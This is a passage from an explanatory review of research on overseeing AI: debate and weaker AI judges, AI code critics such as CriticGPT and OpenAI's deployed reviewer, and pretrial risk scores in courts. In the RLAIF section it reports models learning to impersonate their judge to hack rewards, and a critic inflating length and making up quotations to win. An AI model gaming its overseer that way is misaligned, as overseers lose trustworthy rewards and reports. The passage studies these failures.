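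Where the trade-off exists, the AI's error rate can determine whether the aid looks useful. In this invented example, an aid adds 20 percentage points of accuracy when the AI is wrong and costs 5 points when it is right. If e is the share of answers the AI gets wrong, then:

net change = 20e − 5(1 − e) = 25e − 5

| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Points gained on wrong answers | Points lost on right answers | Net change in accuracy |
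|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.00 | 2.50 | +7.50 |
| 25% | 5.00 | 3.75 | +1.25 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 4.75 | −3.75 |

An experiment in which the AI is wrong half the time, as in consultancy, would show that this aid improves decisions. At the 25 percent error rate in *Confirmation bias*, the gain would probably be too small to detect. In a workplace where the AI errs in 5 percent of cases, the aid would make decisions worse, even though it affects people in the same way. The ranking of explanation styles for plates of food depended on the error rate for the same reason.

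Researchers can partly avoid this problem by reporting participants' accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers, so that readers can calculate overall accuracy at the error rate they expect. But this calculation assumes that the two accuracies stay the same whatever the error rate, and people may check less carefully when errors are rare.

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure when the stakes are high, because a quiz that awards one point per question gives wrong approvals and wrong rejections the same weight. With a 5 percent error rate, the aid prevents one wrong approval in every 100 cases but causes 4.75 wrong rejections. It is still worth having if approving a wrong answer does more than 4.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could easily be true of a drug that might kill a patient.

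### AI judges in place of people

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace them with an AI model weaker than the one it judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of judge on the same kind of debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The AI judges discussed below were not told what to believe beforehand.

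| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72% | 48% |

The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the other changes were statistically significant. Debate therefore affected judges differently, so an experiment with one AI judge is a poor guide to how another judge would do, let alone a person.

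The evidence that debate helps people is weaker than the title suggests. People who read debates ended up choosing the correct statement out of two 58 percent of the time, which is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. They also started below 50 percent, so they would have improved even if they had reconsidered at random. People assigned to consultancy went from 51 percent to 49, leaving a gap of only nine points between the groups. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and chance could produce a gap of up to about 15 points between groups of that size.

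Most of the AI judges already knew many of the answers, which makes them poor stand-ins for an overseer who knows less than the AI they oversee. The researchers also tried telling AI judges to start from a false belief, but they acknowledge that a judge might then follow its instructions instead of revising a belief.

In a May 2026 paper, Elasky and colleagues asked whether debate could supply better rewards for training. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which had no critic. Automatic checks provided the true answers.

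Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point score that weights right and wrong solutions equally. In those pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before, so debate avoided the drawback in the invented example. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals.

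Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairings. There, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and judges checked less themselves once a critic had spoken. In one pairing, judges had worked through the problem themselves in 82 percent of their correct verdicts with consultancy, but in only 31 percent with debate. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could measure both factors before relying on a critic.

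That study measured the quality of the rewards but did not train a model on them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train a model at Google DeepMind, using mathematics problems, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Under ordinary RLAIF, the model learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge. By 60 percent of the way through training, these appeared in almost every solution, and the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell.

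Training the same model to also act as a critic prevented most of this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing longer critiques. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations, which the judge often accepted. Like the Meta chatbot's goodbyes, these tricks emerged through training, so a quiz with fixed answers could not have revealed them.

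These experiments don't test how well people would do in the AI judge's place. A person would probably notice a solution that impersonates the judge, but might be more affected by tiredness, flattery or the confirmation bias that the freelancers may have shown. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers may use an older model to judge a newer one, in which case the AI judge is the real overseer rather than a stand-in for a person. That is a fair defence of the design, but someone still has to establish that the AI judge approves what people would want.

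Mathematics and programming also have answers that a computer can check, so developers wouldn't need a judge for them. The researchers expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect in subjective tasks. The closest evidence on people overseeing AI at work comes from AI models that critique code.

### When experts disagree about the answer

Some of the work that developers most want AI to take over has no answer key. *TASTE*, a benchmark published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with each proposal assigned to four of them. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

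Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, which was 49 percent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 percent only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. The team measured agreement with researchers from the other discussion pair, so it did not come from partners persuading each other.

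Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23 percent, they had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Rereading can correct a misunderstanding, and an experiment might settle whose expectations were right, but no answer key can settle how much novelty should count.

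The finished benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher confidently scored one at least two points higher than the other. Other experts agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60 percent of the time.

Unlike quiz scores, these figures measure agreement with researchers' opinions about proposals. A model that disagrees with a label may have poor judgement, or it may have noticed a flaw the researcher missed. The benchmark does not compare the results of carrying out the proposals. It also omits pairs that researchers found hard to separate, where an overseer would most need help. Anthropic defends the focus on agreement by arguing that human judgement is the only available standard for the tasks that are hardest to verify.

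This would also make it hard to test an oversight aid on such work. Researchers could not tell whether the aid helped when the AI was wrong, because they wouldn't know when it was wrong. They could measure whether the aid made overseers agree more with one another, but a persuasive AI could also increase agreement by leading them all to the same mistake.

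## AI code critics from planted bugs to everyday use

Computer code is harder to check than a quiz answer but easier than a research proposal. A programmer can often show that a bug is real by running the program, but nobody has a complete list of the bugs a program contains. In one oversight method, an AI model points out problems in a piece of code, and a person uses its comments to decide whether the code is good enough. This method has gone from experiment to everyday use.

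OpenAI tested this idea with a model called CriticGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) called the reading-comprehension questions used in earlier debate experiments a "toy setting". They wrote that this work had been invaluable but that researchers now had to prove their methods in more realistic settings. For their own experiments, they used requests from ChatGPT's training data and hired reviewers who could program. About a year and a half later, OpenAI described CriticGPT as too simple to deploy.

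### How contractors planted bugs

To tell whether a critique has found a bug, researchers need to know where a bug is. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant them:

1. A contractor took an answer that ChatGPT had written, mostly in the programming language Python, and added a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. The contractor checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, and made the bug trickier if it didn't. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly.
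4. The contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by AI and one based on their own description of the bug.

In one example, the original code made several separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to repeat a single list, so editing one copy would edit them all.

Contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems. They also gave each critique an overall rating, which the researchers used to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, with RLHF.

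Finally, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and picked one using the reward model's score plus a bonus for each problem raised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more bugs but raised more false alarms.

### People, critics and teams

For comparison, contractors also reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years of Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each example, and could run the code. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs, and contractors who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred CriticGPT's more than 80 percent of the time. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they lacked knowledge of particular software libraries. The researchers expect some programmers could outperform the models.

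In the team condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone, but contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they were about as complete and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. People therefore contributed mostly by filtering out CriticGPT's mistakes.

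### Planted errors and natural ones

McAleese and colleagues also used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had introduced itself and a contractor had noticed during ordinary rating work. For these bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time, and the teams' critiques to human ones 60 percent of the time. CriticGPT's advantage was much smaller than on planted bugs.

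Planted bugs were more serious than natural bugs and harder for people to find. Natural bugs were easier partly because the researchers chose only ones that a person had already caught. Because it was trained on planted bugs, CriticGPT without the search step tended to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely planted, and it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs.

Neither set included natural bugs that people had overlooked, which are the ones overseers most need help with. In a further test that came closer, contractors rechecked answers that an earlier rater had called flawless but CriticGPT had criticized, and found a serious problem in 24 percent of them. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater found comparable problems in only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. However, the 24 percent comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the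 gap doesn't show how much the critiques helped people judge any given answer. Some raters may also have believed a critique that was wrong.

The experiment that measured people's judgement most directly had the least encouraging result. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search step, did not significantly help them. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce working solutions to such hard problems, and the researchers suspect that a single critique was too little effort to expose the flaws in the failing ones.

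### From short answers to whole codebases

OpenAI later built an AI reviewer into Codex, its AI coding system. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice."

One reason is that CriticGPT's input was only a request and a fairly short answer. In a working codebase, a change that looks correct can break another file. The deployed reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code to test a suspicion. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it these abilities. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

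OpenAI also changed its priorities for the critic, accepting somewhat more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers will ignore a reviewer that is slow or often wrong. McAleese and colleagues had left this balance open. They wanted to know which balance would produce the best training data, but testing each one would have meant collecting separate data and training a separate model, which was too expensive.

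The two systems also had different purposes, so unrealistic experiments don't fully explain the change in design. CriticGPT was meant to help contractors rate answers for training, while the deployed reviewer helps programmers decide whether to accept a code change. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a checker used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it is oversensitive. Such a checker can also have extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the programmer intended.

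### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues propose that a reviewer should choose comments with the highest expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a programmer needs five minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes through distraction and lost trust. If a correct comment saves S minutes, a comment is worth making when its chance of being correct exceeds 15/(S + 10).

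| What a correct comment saves | Chance of being correct needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes (a typo in a note) | Never worth making |
| 1 hour (an ordinary bug) | 21% |
| 10 hours (a serious failure) | 2.5% |

These invented figures show why no single balance suits every project. When failures are very expensive, even a comment that is probably wrong can be worth checking. OpenAI calls its setting an "opinionated guess" and lets teams adjust it with written instructions.

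Checking can also take much longer than five minutes. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls dismissing comments on her own code and learning only after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right. If checking takes an hour, a comment about the ordinary bug in the table breaks even only when it is certain to be correct.

The formula also treats each comment separately, although a programmer who has read ten poor comments may skip the eleventh. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima and Bangash, 2026) analysed 7,416 automated comments on changes written by AI agents. Changes with more comments had lower average comment quality and took longer to settle. Complicated changes may attract more comments and also take longer, so the comments may not have caused the delay. *Does AI Code Review Lead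 to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 22,000 comments and found that concise ones were more likely to lead to code changes.

### What the field figures measure

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was checking more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company, as well as every change proposed inside it. Trębacz and colleagues report three measures of how people responded:

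- Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments.
- Authors made a change after 46 percent of comments on code written entirely by Codex, compared with 53 percent of comments on code written by people.
- More than 80 percent of reactions to comments were positive.

These figures come from real users with real code, which CriticGPT's tests lacked. But a changed line doesn't prove there was a bug. Authors often had Codex make the change, and accepting a harmless suggestion can take less time than working out whether it is right. An author can also ignore a correct comment. The reactions come only from people who chose to react, and OpenAI doesn't report how many did.

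Results from other companies show that positive feedback, the share of comments resolved and completion time are only loosely connected. According to *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), an AI reviewer at Google also received more than 80 percent positive feedback, but developers resolved only 40 percent of its comments. At another company, developers resolved 73.8 percent of comments, but changes took longer to complete.

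*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 AI comments on open-source Python projects. Developers marked 72.9 percent of comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67.2 percent from Cursor and 54.8 percent from Codex. That mark can mean that someone fixed a problem or only that someone closed the discussion. The researchers also read 470 discussions that developers had left unresolved, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment. A ranking of the three products by this measure is therefore weak evidence of which one finds the most bugs.

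The gap between 46 and 53 percent is also hard to interpret. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about as effective on AI-written code as on human-written code. But the same underlying model writes and reviews the AI-written code, so it might overlook its own mistakes. An overlooked mistake produces no comment, so it can't lower the share of comments that developers act on. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that Codex left an average of 0.89 comments on changes written by Codex and 0.91 on changes written by other AI products, but these averages don't measure how many bugs it missed either.

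OpenAI also says that fewer accepted changes have later needed bug fixes, but gives no figures. The reviewer checks every change inside the company, so there is no comparison group, and better coding models or other checks could explain the improvement.

Independent researchers have compared workload and review speed with and without AI reviewers, but not bugs, the outcome that matters most. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used the introduction of Copilot's reviewer on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, as a natural experiment. Projects that adopted it received many more proposed changes at first. Changes submitted by people got through review faster, while those from automated accounts took longer.

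*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects accepted 45 percent of AI-written changes reviewed only by AI tools, compared with 68 percent of those reviewed only by people. People may have spent their time on the more promising changes, so the difference doesn't show that AI review caused more rejections.

### Counting the bugs that reviewers miss

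Researchers can identify missed bugs by going back to old code whose bugs were discovered later. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark of 1,000 changes to open-source projects this way. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the project accepted the change and missed the other half, which were fixed later. AI agents reviewed the original changes without being told that there was a bug.

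The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, mentioned 79.6 percent of the bugs people had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed, counting only its top five comments. This is much better evidence that AI reviewers can find errors people overlook than CriticGPT's natural bugs provided. Agents did much worse on private company code, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project.

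Yang and colleagues also estimate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1 percent of the bugs. No teams took part in an experiment. The figure is what people caught plus the agent's share of what they missed:

50% + (50% × 0.642) = 82.1%

This assumes that people would recognize every correct comment and would review just as carefully with an AI's help. An earlier controlled study of expert developers, which Yang and colleagues cite, gives reason to doubt this. AI-written reviews drew developers' attention to different parts of the code and increased the number of minor problems they found, but not the number of serious ones, and didn't save them time.

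The benchmark also shows that the best balance can depend on the model. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list of problems raised the share of bugs in its top five comments by about five percentage points, at similar cost. The same request hardly helped Claude Opus 5, which already listed more. But the researchers measured only whether agents found the known bugs, not whether the extra comments were worth reading.

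### Relying on a clean review

A reviewer that comments only when its confidence is fairly high will often leave no comments. OpenAI's reviewer commented on only 36 percent of changes written entirely by Codex. Programmers then have to decide what the lack of comments means. Trębacz says in her talk that some people have started to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code is safe, and she and her colleagues call overreliance a serious risk.

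*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how reliable an AI reviewer's approval is. Three Claude models reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The models approved at least 45 percent of the wrong changes at every setting, and rejected about 9 percent of the correct ones across all settings.

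Suppose one change in six is wrong, and a reviewer approves 45 percent of wrong changes and 91 percent of correct ones. The share of approved changes that are still wrong is:

(1/6 × 0.45) / (1/6 × 0.45 + 5/6 × 0.91) ≈ 9%

Approval lowers the risk of a wrong change from about 17 percent to 9 percent, which is useful but far from a guarantee. The true performance may be better, because for 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the stricter tests may have required something the original request did not. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a code-review product.

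Programmers seem to know about the problem. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those asked about AI review, 54 percent said its comments missed important issues at least half the time. Forty-six percent worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI. Most also thought AI had improved their reviews. The researchers found helpful strategies for most of the problems developers described, but none for overreliance.

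At another company, people did less of the checking as AI review became more common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records covering 28 months, during which managers set a goal of doubling the number of completed changes per engineer. The share of changes with an AI review rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent, while the share with any human review fell from 89 percent to 68 percent. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 percent to 21 percent.

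Trust in AI may not be the main reason, because the number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But that measure misses bugs nobody has noticed, and it can't show whether programmers still understand the code well enough to catch the AI's mistakes.

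### What survived deployment

CriticGPT's basic finding, that AI critiques can help people find errors, carried over to everyday use. Programmers act on many of the AI comments they receive, and AI reviewers can find bugs that human reviewers miss. How much this reduces serious failures is still unknown. A company could measure this by hiding the AI's comments on a random half of its code changes and comparing how many serious bugs emerge from each half over the following months.

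CriticGPT's experiments were less useful for deciding how to build an AI reviewer. They used short pieces of code, so they could not show how much a reviewer gains from reading the whole codebase and running it. They also could not show how many false alarms to accept, because that depends on how much harm a missed bug would do and how much time people have to check comments, both of which may be very different for a hospital and a hobbyist.

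## Risk scores judged by online workers and by courts

Criminal courts are one of the few high-stakes settings where researchers have studied people overseeing an algorithm both in experiments and at work. Programmers can often test an AI reviewer's comment, but a judge who jails someone against a risk score's advice never learns what that person would have done if released. The evidence from courts is about human oversight in general, not a training method such as RLHF, because most of the algorithms are simple formulas and nobody trains them on judges' reactions.

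### What a judge may do with a score

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes one widely used example, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Local rules turn these into a recommendation, which the judge may accept, modify or ignore.

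In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to get out of jail. The Associated Press (2019) described a hearing there for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The court commissioner, a judicial officer, called it "a close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation to order a signature bond. According to PBS Wisconsin, the man came to court two months later but failed to return in October. One case can't show whether the recommendation was good, because some low-risk people will still miss court.

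### Online workers against a commercial tool

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared a commercial risk tool called COMPAS with people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They showed each of 400 online workers 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and number of earlier offences. The workers predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. A formula that used only two features did about as well as COMPAS, which used 137.

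The workers learned after each prediction whether they had been right, whereas judges may wait months to find out what happened, or never find out. Lin, Jung and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 645 workers in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), randomly choosing which workers got feedback. They used four sets of cases, two of which appear below. The figures with feedback come from each worker's last ten answers, when they had had time to learn.

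| | Any new arrest | Arrest for violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defendants rearrested | 48% | 11% |
| Accuracy of workers with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Accuracy of workers without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65% | 89% |

In the first column, which uses the same data as the original study, workers scored only two points lower without feedback. Feedback therefore explains little of Dressel and Farid's result, although *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the workers' good performance a likely artefact of feedback.

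Feedback mattered much more when rearrest was rare. Lin and colleagues repeatedly told workers how uncommon violent rearrest was, but workers who got no feedback still greatly overestimated the risk. They misjudged 40 of every 100 defendants. Only 11 in 100 were rearrested for a violent crime, so at least 29 of the 40 errors must have been false alarms.

Accuracy also overstates COMPAS's performance in the second column, because predicting that nobody would be rearrested would be right 89 percent of the time too. Comparing how well people and tools rank defendants by risk is a fairer test. In another set of cases, 9 percent of defendants went back to prison. Some workers read fuller descriptions of these defendants, with details such as employment and drug use. When these workers got no feedback, the half of defendants they rated riskiest included 58 percent of those who went back to prison,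 compared with 50 percent by chance and 74 percent for an established tool called the LSI-R.

Lin and colleagues conclude that algorithms can outperform people "in ecologically valid settings". Their changes made the task more like a court's, but the people making predictions were still online workers reading tidy summaries, and their predictions didn't affect anyone's freedom.

### Online workers who see the score

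These experiments compare people with an algorithm, whereas an overseer sees the algorithm's answer before deciding. Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict what defendants would do and showed some of them a risk score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, workers who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The score reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race. In a similar experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, workers changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

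Green and Chen's result fits a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at noticing its mistakes.

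### Virginia judges and young defendants

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, which comes after the pretrial hearing. One aim was to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) evaluated the change in two ways.

The first analysis compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to jail or prison. These people are nearly alike, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff probably comes from the recommendation. Judges were 6 percentage points less likely to incarcerate those who just qualified, and gave them sentences about 23 percent shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of all recommendations for an alternative.

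Stevenson and Doleac then compared how sentences changed for people who were and weren't eligible for the score. Among nonviolent offenders, judges became harsher on those with high scores and more lenient on those with low scores, while the overall incarceration rate stayed the same. If the scores had helped judges identify risk, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

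Judges' treatment of young people helps explain this. Youth is a strong predictor of crime and raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. After the scores were introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. An experiment that grades participants only on how well they predict crime would count much of this leniency as error, though a judge might consider it just. Simulations in the version Stevenson and Doleac published in 2024 suggest that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

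Other observational studies look more favourable to risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 of them, in which the tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). That would reduce an incarceration rate of 50 percent to about 39 percent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A court that adopts a risk tool may change other policies at the same time, and in a before-and-after comparison the effects of those changes can look like effects of the tool.

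### Two randomized trials

A randomized trial avoids that problem. In Dane County, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks gave the commissioner a printout of the PSA if the case number was even and withheld it otherwise. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests from this trial. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah.

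The table compares judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations, whether or not the judges saw them. Some of the Utah figures are calculated from the published ones.

| Judge's decision | Dane County, PSA withheld | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA withheld | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
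| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

In both places, seeing the PSA raised agreement with its recommendations by about six percentage points. The overall agreement rate would greatly overstate the score's influence, since judges in Dane County made the recommended decision 70 percent of the time without seeing it. Judges therefore seem to move only part of the way towards an algorithm's advice, as people do in laboratory studies.

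The direction of the overrides differed even between court systems. When judges disagreed with the PSA, those in Dane County were usually more lenient than it recommended, while those in Utah were usually harsher. As a result, showing judges the PSA left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged in Dane County but reduced it in Utah.

Utah's procedure was also closer to the laboratory task, because judges there decided from paper files, with no hearing and no arguments from lawyers. They disagreed with the score more often than judges in Dane County did, although they had less other information to rely on. The two places differ in too many ways to tell why from this comparison.

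### Why better advice might not reduce crime

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report the final results for Dane County in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The PSA clearly affected some decisions. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners ordered a signature bond in 45 percent of cases when they saw the PSA and 58 percent when they did not. But 28 percent of people in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness.

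The Utah paper mainly uses its trial to demonstrate a statistical method. Judges in the trial released more people without cash bail when they saw the PSA risk score. The paper's published figures imply that about 17 percent of people were rearrested when judges saw the score and 16 percent when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of effect in Dane County. The PSA did not distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk people there, since people with high scores for missing court did so only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have done little to change behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision.

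If that estimate is right, even a very good score could hardly have affected crime. Suppose the score changes the decision in 10 percent of cases, and 5 percent of the people in those cases respond to bail. The crime rate could then change by at most half a percentage point:

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

A trial of this size could not detect such a small change. The result is therefore good evidence that giving commissioners the PSA did not greatly reduce crime, but weak evidence about how well they used it. In a laboratory prediction task, by contrast, every improvement in judgement raises the participant's score.

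Dane County adopted the PSA before it had the results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report.

### Measuring mistakes when some outcomes are unseen

Researchers can also ask whether the score made judges' decisions more accurate, even if those decisions did little to prevent crime. This is hard because nobody can observe what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Comparing them with people who got a signature bond could mislead, because judges may have had good reasons to treat the two groups differently.

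Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomized trial can partly solve the problem. They count two kinds of mistake, giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one. Let m be the share of cases with the first mistake, b the share in which the judge requires cash bail, and p the unknown share of people who would commit a crime if given a signature bond. Correct decisions to require bail make up p − m of all cases, so unnecessary bail makes up b − (p − m):

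error rate = m + b − (p − m) = 2m + b − p

Random assignment makes p about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers compare them:

change in error rate = 2 × (change in m) + (change in b)

The interim counts that Imai and colleagues published in 2020 can illustrate this. When judges saw the PSA, m was 21.3 percent instead of 22.4, and b was 25.6 percent instead of 25.2:

2 × (−1.1) + 0.4 = −1.8 percentage points

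By a rough calculation, chance alone could produce a difference of about seven points in either direction, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected in the interim data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi nevertheless call the trial reasonably powered. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement.

How well the PSA would do without a judge is harder to tell, because it never made the final decision. When a judge required cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond, the outcome under the PSA's choice is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even with this uncertainty, they found that the PSA alone would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. They found the same for Llama 3, a language model they gave the same facts.

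Whether that makes the judges better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When the concern was missed court dates, the data clearly favoured the judges only if unnecessary bail was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35.

In the experiments with online workers, by contrast, the algorithm was usually at least as accurate as people. But those workers predicted crime, and most of the comparisons used other tools. Other field evidence favours algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) in which a machine-learning model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent compared with judges' real decisions. Stevenson and Doleac argue that such simulations may overestimate judges' errors, because leniency towards the young can look like poor prediction.

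Trials of judges may also underestimate the PSA's effect, because the same judge decides cases with and without it. A judge who learns from the scores may apply that knowledge to cases without them, but the researchers assume that seeing the PSA in one case does not affect the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' biases could alter the effect a trial estimates.

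### Outside information and accountability

In most of the laboratory studies, people and the algorithm receive the same facts. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes one of the best reasons to have a human overseer, which is that the human may know something the algorithm doesn't. In Dane County, the judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and ties to the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the incident.

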